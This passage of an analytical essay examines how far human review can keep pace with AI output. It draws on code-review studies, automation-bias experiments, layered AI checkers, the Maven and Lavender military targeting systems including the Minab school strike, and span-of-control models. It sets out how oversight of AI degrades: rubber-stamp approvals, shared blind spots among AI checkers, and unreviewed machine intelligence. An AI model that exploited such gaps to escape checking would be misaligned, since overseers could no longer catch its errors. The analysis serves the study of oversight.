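Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements. They say their argument doesn't require a value for τ and that their examples are schematic. They also describe the change as abrupt, which seems doubtful for an organization as a whole. Some decisions take five minutes to understand and others take five hours, so as the load grows, reviewers should stop understanding the hard ones long before the easy ones. Romanchuk and Bondar also assume that somebody must approve every decision separately. Their remedy is to drop that assumption and make someone responsible for a whole batch or system.

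### A company that doubled its output

The best measurements come from a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

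The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimate that AI accounts for only a 46 percent increase. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

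| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Assuming the shares and the total volume are measured from the same starting months, the number of changes that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

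Silent approvals suggest ritual review but don't prove it. A reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add, and about half of all changes already got only a silent approval before the AI tools spread. The data also don't show the damage one would expect from empty approvals. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, because their measures miss hidden defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may never have caught much. The data can't distinguish either possibility from damage that nobody has noticed yet.

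AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of the same size by the same author. The company kept up by letting more work skip human review.

Records from open-source projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that publish AI software. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it seems to come from a minority of heavy users. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30 percent, but it was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before the AI tools left any trace. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that contributors closed without explicit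 review most of the changes that people and AI had made together, and that changes by people with little ownership of the code received less scrutiny than those by core members. If newcomers make more mistakes, giving their changes less scrutiny is the reverse of what the checking rule recommends.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Code review data show how often people check work, and experiments can show how well they do it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combine results from 420 papers in which people did a task alone and with generative AI. People with AI outscored people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70 percent of people without it. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the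 two did better alone.

The same three researchers had found this pattern in 2024, in 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. Combining people with AI produced a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against whichever of the two did better alone. The loss was less certain than that figure suggests, since it disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. The newer analysis found the loss again in almost entirely different studies, which makes it harder to dismiss.

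"The better of the two" is a demanding standard because an official often doesn't know in advance whether the person or the AI will be better. With a superhuman tool, the official knows it will be the AI, and combinations do worst in this case. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 results, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. So a ministry that lets its staff revise a superhuman tool's outputs as they see fit should expect worse average results than the tool would give alone. It might still be right to do so where one mistake could be disastrous, since average results are a poor guide to rare disasters.

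*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) shows how the loss comes about. It reports an experiment with caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help clients with programmes such as food stamps. The researchers wrote 770 difficult multiple-choice questions of the kind a caseworker might get, and experts verified the answers. Caseworkers without help got 49 percent right. Others saw suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set between 53 and 100 percent.

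The best chatbots, which were right at least 96 percent of the time, raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 points, to about 76 percent. The caseworkers would have scored 20 points higher if they had copied every suggestion. On easy questions, which the unaided group mostly got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds. The caseworkers rejected much good advice and accepted much bad advice, so f was high and d was low.

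*Automation bias* means accepting bad advice because a machine gave it. Studies disagree about how common it is among people who know their job. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then got advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the rounds where they could have checked the advice by eye, the public followed wrong AI advice an estimated 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent. Training may explain the difference, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and cadets aren't yet officers.

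The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of all these trials. The advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so this would mean people rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes people who kept a first answer that the AI agreed with, in which case it doesn't measure distrust.

Researchers found no automation bias in an earlier experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, which is the nearest thing to a test of serving officials. They ran the experiment shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against people claiming childcare benefits, so the participants may have been unusually wary.

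*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that earlier research exaggerated automation bias. Most of the surveyed studies that found the bias used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or gave experts tasks unlike their own. Studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker bias or none. Radiologists are an exception. In an experiment that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes, their accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

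*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Offices can unintentionally create such work, for example by requiring a written reason only from staff who depart from the tool's recommendation. Jemielniak argues that a machine's output becomes a default in this way, and that contesting it is a burden even for staff who doubt it.

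Better tools may also make people worse at checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of older research in which people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one, and made worse choices. If this finding holds in government, an analyst who has seen 2,000 correct outputs in a row will be less likely to notice an error in the next one. The checking rule treats p and d as separate numbers, but d would then fall as p falls.

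### Letting AI check AI

The obvious solution is to have machines do the checking too. Whether that works depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the tool.

Suppose that 200 of the agency's 10,000 outputs are wrong and that an AI checker misses one error in ten. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the tool's, 20 errors get past one checker and 2 get past two. Now suppose that a fifth of the errors are invisible to every checker, perhaps because all the systems learned from the same faulty records. If p is the error rate, m the share of visible errors that each checker misses, s the invisible share and k the number of checkers, the error rate that remains is

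p × [s + (1 − s) × mᵏ].

Adding checkers shrinks only the second term in the brackets.

| AI checkers | Errors left if mistakes are independent | Errors left if a fifth are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 2 | 42 |
| 3 | fewer than 1 | 40 |

The 40 remaining errors are also hard to suspect, because every system agrees on them. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI verification can create false confidence for this reason. They don't measure what fraction of errors the systems share, which surely varies by task.

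*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of the problem. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and another agent, from a different family of models, audited a random sample of their work. The auditing agent mostly agreed with the others, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that models from different families may make similar errors, and that their own checks, of 30 papers at each stage, were small.

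Checkers are more likely to be independent when they use a different method from the tool that did the work. A program that tests an exploit by running it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the exploit, and an inspector who visits a bridge doesn't have a language model's blind spots. An agency can therefore ask its tools for outputs in a form that is easy to test, such as a theorem with its proof or a claim with a reference to the exact paragraph that supports it, though there may be no such form for a diplomatic strategy.

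People can also test the automated checks by sampling. Suppose analysts pick n outputs at random from those that passed every automated check, examine them thoroughly and find no errors. If the true error rate were q, the chance of finding none would be (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn). That chance falls to 5 percent when qn is about 3, so after a sample with no errors the agency can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3/n. The invented agency's analysts can examine 1,000 outputs a day, so a day's sample with no errors would put the rate below 0.3 percent, whether the tools produced 10,000 outputs or a million.

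This is a much better use of 800 analyst-hours than spending 4.8 minutes on every output, and it suits the arrangement that Romanchuk and Bondar recommend, in which someone answers for a whole batch. It works only if analysts can recognize an error when they study an output properly, and they can't check a forecast until the outcome is known. Sampling also can't show whether the tools are working on the right question, which someone with authority still has to decide. It is also poor at detecting rare disasters. To show that fewer than one output in 100,000 is wrong, the analysts would have to check about 300,000 outputs without finding an error. That would take 300 working days, and they would have to start again if the agency replaced the tool in the meantime.

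## AI targeting in war as a test of human review

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, is the clearest case so far of a state bureaucracy taking in large amounts of machine output. It counts as a superhuman tool only because it can go through more possible targets, faster, than people can. Nobody has publicly shown that it is better than people at judging what an object is or whether to strike it.

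The software does not recognize objects reliably in all conditions. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a group that records civilian harm, reports that snow, thick foliage and decoys hinder the software, and that its accuracy can drop below 30 percent in deserts where weather quickly changes the landscape. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, said that Microsoft's early software sorted objects only into people and vehicles because the company found finer distinctions too hard. Practised human screeners could tell a weapon on a shoulder from a basket of groceries. The software has improved since, and Manson cautions against judging today's version by that example.

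Better detection also doesn't settle how to respond to what is detected. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader's compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, when Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. Barakat says they were farm labourers driving home from work, but the US military rejected his claim.

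### From sensor to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven, the programme behind the platform, in 2017 because its drones and satellites recorded far more than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cites a 2022 estimate from the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company. One analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from Maxar's satellites. Keeping up would take more than 20,000 full-time analysts.

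The system takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Recognition software puts yellow boxes around possible targets on a shared screen. Once a user selects a target, another program ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. More recently, language models have helped analysts find patterns across thousands of detections and develop courses of action.

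People take part at several points in the process. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the sequence used by the army's 18th Airborne Corps. Intelligence analysts review the images the software highlighted. Staff narrow the list to lawful targets and rank them. A request to strike then goes to the chain of command for approval, a firing unit carries out the strike, and analysts examine the damage. Maven passes the file from one person to the next. The military maintains that a commander always makes the final decision.

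Much of the gain comes from ending clerical work. The Pentagon's chief AI officer says staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says his people spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

### Twenty people and a thousand targets

In an often-quoted claim about Maven, Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of 2,000. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors involved in building the system, and watched one exercise. The corps achieved this result in exercises, firing at practice targets, and Probasco gives no target counts or error rates. According to Airwars, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency,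 later said the small team had outperformed the larger one.

The figure of 1,000 an hour began as a goal. In August 2024 Probasco reported that army leaders hoped firing units would make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* called this the "ultimate goal" in the same month. According to Airwars, Whitworth said in 2025, in nearly the same words, that the system could already do this. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, relaying a report in The Register, says he claimed 1,000 *recommendations* an hour. That is a much weaker claim, because software can produce recommendations at any speed, whether or not anyone reads them.

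Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Her book also cites an anonymous official at Whitworth's agency, who credits language models with a fivefold gain in speed on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The 5,000 figure may restate that official's claim, in which case nobody has confirmed it separately.

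The number of targets actually struck is better documented. The US government announced more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 11,000 by the 32nd day, an average of about 350 a day. This agrees with a CSIS estimate, which Newsmax reported, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

| Targets per day | What the number counts | Where it comes from |
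|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | Decisions or recommendations, if 1,000 an hour continued all day | An army goal in 2024, an official's claim later |
| 1,000 | Targets processed before language models | Manson |
| 5,000 | Targets processed with language models | Manson, possibly from an anonymous official |
| Over 1,000 | Targets struck on the first day in Iran | US government |
| 300 to 500 | Targets struck after three weeks | CSIS estimate |

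All of these could be true at once if 1,000 an hour is a short peak, or if people dismiss most of what the system proposes. Strikes ran at 6 to 10 percent of the 5,000 targets a day that Maven could supposedly process. Slow approval might explain that gap, but so might a shortage of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But planners had time to prepare the first day's target list before the war, and Manson says AI was not solely responsible for the total.

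### How long people look

If a cell of 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which supplies the platform, described a similar pace to Bloomberg. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is about 2.4 minutes per target. Sankar meant this as praise for the product, but if he is right, each target got very little human attention at that stage.

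Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven, changed his mind, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is consistent with *automation bias*, but it is one soldier's experience, and it does not show how many suggestions were wrong or how many a later reviewer stopped.

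A more extreme account concerns Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza. At one stage it listed 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars said he spent "20 seconds for each target", handled dozens a day, and contributed nothing beyond a stamp of approval. The Israeli military disputed such accounts in April 2024, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

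If the source's account is accurate, the number of targets alone can't explain why each review took only 20 seconds. Reviewing ninety targets at that pace takes half an hour. Unless other duties filled the rest of the day, the reviewer could have spent five minutes on each. Presumably someone decided that longer reviews weren't worth the time, which is a different failure from a reviewer being unable to keep up.

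The US military may not be able to tell whether its human reviewers are catching AI's targeting mistakes. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian in those strikes, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore meant. Unless the military records which strikes began with a machine's suggestion, it can't compare their error rate with that of other strikes.

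Whitworth also said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence that no human had reviewed. The commanders would have to do any checking themselves.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cited an early count of at least 168 dead from UN and Iranian officials. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* gives a later figure of more than 150, including at least 123 children.

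The Pentagon began an investigation in March. It still had not released the results in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The fullest account of the findings comes from a September Bloomberg report, based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials. The officials who described the inquiry spoke anonymously.

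The error reportedly began long before the war. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. By 2017 commercial satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound, and by 2018 they showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database. People reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody corrected the entry.

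Some Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but it did not do so in this case. Palantir says that it is not responsible for data quality or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was to blame. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

Fewer people were in place who might have caught the error, and they had less time. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets and checking that each one suited the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in minutes with Maven's help, according to the officials cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike, and no member of those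 teams reviewed the Minab site. Tom's Hardware cites a Brennan Center report that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had closed the military's centre for civilian protection and halved the staff of its office for operational testing.

It would therefore be wrong to say that AI caused the strike, because planners working by hand from the same database, under the same orders for an overwhelming first day, could have chosen the same building. An analyst who had to collect material from several systems might have found the 2019 note, but the later reviews make that far from certain. Maven seems to have added speed and led some of its users to believe, mistakenly, that it was checking the intelligence for them.

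After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies. So a machine check of this kind was probably feasible before the war, but nobody had made it one of Maven's tasks. Reviewing a random sample of targets would have been a poor substitute, because even a flawless review of 100 of the roughly 1,000 targets from the first day would have had only about a one in ten chance of including the school.

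Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. This legal finding doesn't settle what part the software played in the strike. The White House responded by dismissing the Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report.

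### Somalia before and after Maven

One terrible mistake can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more common. Shabibi tried to address the wider question in the Airwars study, published on 18 November 2026. The Intercept, a news site, carried it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Manson's book dates Maven's arrival in Somalia to December 2017. The study compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes there in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The counts below are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

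| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the additional deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 extra deaths came from the higher toll per strike. The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak, because the last row amounts to roughly 9 of 64 strikes in the earlier period and more than 30 of 153 in the later one, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

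Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so strikes would be expected to increase if it worked. But other things changed too. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The study's "before" period therefore includes about nine months under the looser rules. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of contractors.

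Military officials credited the increase in strikes to Somali forces, who had become better at gathering information and developing targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) gives the official count as 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 in the early part of 2019. The 2018 total was only about a third higher than the 2017 total, and Maven did not arrive until near the end of 2017.

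The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm. The comparison also has no control, such as a similar conflict where forces did not use Maven. The 2017 software recognized objects in drone video, and the platform added language models much later, so the results don't apply well to Iran. The study is more useful for checking the promise by Maven's backers that AI would protect civilians, because the Somali figures show no sign that it did. A Palantir spokesperson responded to the study by calling the technology critical to protecting civilians in war.

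### Capacity and checking

Capacity almost certainly rose, because software can now screen drone footage that would once have gone unwatched. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the large multiples reported come from exercises, officials and a supplier, and none includes an error rate.

The drop from hours to minutes is weaker evidence of reduced checking than it appears. If Cukor's 97 percent figure is right, a target that took five hours got only nine minutes of analysis, so software that collected the data instantly could cut the job to nine minutes without reducing the analysis. But officials who spoke to Bloomberg describe a loss of checking in the Iran campaign. Staff relied on a system to detect stale intelligence, which it didn't do, and no civilian-harm specialist looked at the school. The evidence for other operations is weaker, and consists mainly of the account from Manson's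 targeter and calculations based on other people's claims.

In Iran, Maven saved time on targeting and human review fell short, but the software didn't make the poor review inevitable. American leaders chose the pace of the first day and cut the offices that might have slowed it. They could have used the hours Maven saved to examine each target more closely. Human approval also didn't hold the campaign to a rate at which staff could check every target properly. Commanders approved more than 1,000 targets anyway, and because human attention was limited, reviewers missed errors instead of falling behind.

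## How many tools one person can supervise

Maven gave its users a single platform to watch. A ministry with many tools also has to decide how many to assign to each official, and managers have argued about the same question for human subordinates for about a century. *Span of control* is the number of subordinates, human or machine, that one person can direct effectively. If the span is small, a government that buys more tools also has to find more supervisors, and then people to supervise those supervisors.

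Small changes in the number of subordinates per supervisor greatly affect how many supervisors and layers an organization needs. Meier and Bohte (2003), in *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, give the example of an organization with 600 front-line workers. It needs 202 supervisors in five layers if each supervises four people, but 150 in four layers if each supervises five.

### Counting relationships

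The best-known argument for small spans of control is a calculation that V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, published in 1933. Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted it in *Papers on the Science of Administration*.

Graicunas thought managers underestimated their burden because they counted only their subordinates. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each of them alone, which makes two relationships. He also deals with Dick while Harry is there and with Harry while Dick is there, which makes two more, since people behave differently in company. What Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick bring the total to six, because Tom has to bear both in mind when he gives them joint work.

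With n subordinates, there are n relationships of the first kind and n(n − 1) between one subordinate and another. Each subordinate can also appear in the company of any combination of the others. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such combinations, which gives n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) group relationships. The total is

n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1).

| Subordinates | One to one | Between subordinates | In groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
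| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

Adding a fifth subordinate increases the manager's workforce by a quarter but more than doubles the number of relationships. (Graicunas put the gain in working capacity at 20 percent, apparently by mistake.) Graicunas concluded that nobody should supervise more than five people whose work interlocks, and that four was probably better.

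The formula counts every possible relationship, whether or not anyone has to deal with it. It gives a daily quarrel between two deputies the same weight as a seven-person meeting that never takes place. By this count, a school administrator with 14 teachers has 114,870 relationships to manage, but the administrator attends to very few of them.

Graicunas's argument from the number of relationships to a limit on subordinates is even weaker. He assumed that a supervisor could watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 involving groups of them. Those are the figures for four subordinates, so he assumed the limit he was trying to establish. His other evidence was that most people can repeat no more than six digits after hearing them once, which has little bearing on how many people someone can supervise.

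He made a sensible exception for routine work and for subordinates whose jobs are unconnected. A British general commanding an infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. This exception could cover many of an official's tools. A translation system and a harvest model don't interact, so an official with ten unconnected tools has 10 relationships to manage, where the formula would give 5,210. But when one tool uses another's output, as when the harvest model relies on a weather model, somebody has to know how errors in the weather model affect the harvest model.

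### Spans in schools and hospitals

Simon (1946) complained in *The Proverbs of Administration* that principles of management resembled proverbs because each had an equally plausible opposite. For example, the advice to have each manager supervise few people conflicts with the advice to keep the number of levels small, because smaller spans require more levels, and each level can delay a decision.

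Simon illustrated the conflict with two proposals for the same small health department. The first recommends appointing a chief inspector and a head nurse because the health officer is overloaded, with all eleven employees reporting directly to him. The second finds that these posts already exist and cause needless delay, and recommends abolishing them so that nine people would report to the health officer. Either proposal would look reasonable on its own. Simon wrote that advocates of small spans had suggested three, five and even eleven as the right number, but none had explained how they got it.

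This was a little unfair to Luther Gulick, who edited the volume that included Graicunas's paper. Gulick had written that the right span depends on how varied the work is, how stable the organization is and how spread out it is. More than sixty years later, Meier and Bohte tested his ideas on 678 Texas school districts, using data from 1994 to 1997.

The districts averaged 13.8 teachers per school administrator, with a range from 3.0 to 30.5, and 2.4 school administrators per central office administrator. Both ratios were lower where staff had more varied roles, and the teacher ratio was also lower where more teachers left each year. Together, the factors in the study explained about a third of the variation in the teacher ratio and a quarter of the variation in the central office ratio.

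Districts with wider spans had slightly better test scores, after allowing for pupils' backgrounds, class sizes and spending. One more teacher per administrator was associated with scores about a tenth of a point higher, which is tiny compared with the model's typical error of about 7 points in predicting a district's score. It is also only a correlation, and districts already doing well may need fewer administrators. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that supervision fails beyond five or six subordinates. But teachers are trained professionals who mostly work alone in their own classrooms, which is close to the exception Graicunas allowed.

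Studies of hospitals, where staff depend on each other more, are less encouraging. *Not too narrow, not too broad* (Jacobsen, Hansen and Pedersen, 2023) surveyed 393 nursing managers and 1,699 nurses in Denmark. Nurses reported more active leadership and higher job satisfaction under managers with medium spans than under those with narrow or wide ones. *Size does matter* (2017), a case study of three large wards, found that nurses and their immediate managers had trouble keeping an overview, coordinating and following up. But *Span of control and ethical leadership in highly professionalized public organizations*, a survey of Danish hospital doctors by Jensen, Hansen and colleagues, found no statistical association between managers' spans and ethical leadership. None of these hospital studies measured whether span affected how many mistakes managers caught, which is what an agency would most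 want to know about the people supervising its tools.

### Passing up the hard cases

A better approach is to ask how much of the supervisor's time each subordinate needs. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano 2000) treats an organization as a group of people solving problems, some common and some rare. Learning takes effort, so it would be wasteful for everyone to learn to solve the rare ones. Front-line workers learn the common problems and pass the others up to specialists. A worker who is stuck doesn't know who has the answer, so the problem goes up one level at a time until someone can solve it or it is no longer worth asking. This is a form of *management by exception*, in which routine cases proceed and only unusual ones go to a superior.

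Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, set out the limit this places on a manager. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can't solve a share u of them, and each request for help takes a fraction h of the manager's day. Then n workers take up n × u × h of the day. This can't be more than 1, so

n ≤ 1 / (u × h).

If workers can settle four cases in five by themselves, and each of the others takes the manager two hours of an eight-hour day, then u is 0.2, h is 0.25 and the manager can supervise 20 workers. Training that lets workers settle nine cases in ten raises the span to 40, and so does halving the time it takes to help. A request takes the manager's time even if the manager doesn't know the answer.

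Some evidence suggests that this kind of organization works. Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, fitted such a model to data on American law offices and estimated that hierarchy raises their output by at least 30 percent. They call the effect "substantial but not dramatic", because legal problems vary and solutions usually have to be tailored to the client.

The formula needs one change before it applies to tools. A human worker in the model meets one problem a day, but a tool may produce thousands of outputs. If each tool produces r outputs a day, sends up a share u of them, and the official spends t minutes on each, then an official with 480 working minutes can supervise

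480 / (r × u × t)

tools. The invented agency has 10 tools that produce 100 recommendations a day each. The table shows what happens to the span of one official as the tools change.

| Outputs per tool per day | Share sent up | Minutes on each | Tools per official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 24 | 10 |
| 100 | 2% | 48 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 24 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 24 | 10 |

In the first row, one official can supervise the whole portfolio. If the tools become ten times faster and nothing else improves, the agency needs ten officials. Faster tools don't increase the number one official can supervise unless they also refer a smaller share of their work to the official or make each case quicker to decide.

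All this depends on the tool referring the cases it can't handle to the official. In Garicano's model, workers always recognize a problem they can't solve, but a tool can be wrong without signaling any doubt, and its mistake is then treated as routine. If 5 percent of the agency's 1,000 daily recommendations are wrong and the tools refer 20, at least 30 errors get past the official, even if all 20 are errors. So the official in the first row has time to supervise ten tools but may be supervising them badly. Someone would have to check a sample of the routine cases to find out.

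The model also assumes that people higher up know how to solve the harder problems. With a superhuman tool this is usually false, because the official knows less about the task than the tool does. Sending up the technically hardest cases would waste time and might produce worse answers, as happened when people revised the advice of better systems in the experiments described earlier. The cases worth sending up are those where the official can contribute something the tool lacks, such as news of a strike that isn't in the data yet or the authority to decide what a playground is for.

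### Operators and robots

Engineers developed a similar formula to estimate how many robots one person could run. The estimate, called *fan-out*, is based on how long each robot can be left alone and how long it needs attention. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed it in 2003 in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*.

Suppose an operator spends 30 seconds giving a robot instructions, after which it can work for 300 seconds before it needs help. During those 300 seconds the operator can attend to ten other robots for 30 seconds each, and then the first one is ready again. Counting the first, that makes eleven:

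fan-out = time alone / time needed from the operator + 1 = 300/30 + 1 = 11.

This is Garicano's ratio in another form. Each robot takes up 30 seconds of the operator's time in every 330-second cycle, or one eleventh. In 2004, Olsen and Stephen Wood tested the relationship with simulated robots and reported that the experiments validated it.

An operator with eleven robots has no spare time at all, so any delay with one robot makes the others wait. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added this waiting to the formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs* (2008). If each robot also waits 45 seconds for the operator, then

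fan-out = 300 / (30 + 45) + 1 = 5.

A study simulated one person supervising several unmanned aircraft. An aircraft might wait while the operator worked out what it was doing or dealt with another aircraft, or because the operator hadn't noticed that it needed help. Including these waits cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67 percent, and the largest part of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. A highly automated version used management by exception, which should have reduced the queues, but the predicted number was still 36 percent lower than without waiting.

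The adjusted formula counts all of the waiting against the operator's capacity. This seems right when the operator spends that time working out what a robot is doing, but too strict when the robot is queueing behind another one, because the operator is then doing useful work. In the example with five robots, the operator gives instructions only 40 percent of the time. The operator could physically handle more robots, but the robots would wait longer. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm a delay would do, which is small for a survey robot that sits still for a minute but serious for an aircraft short of fuel.

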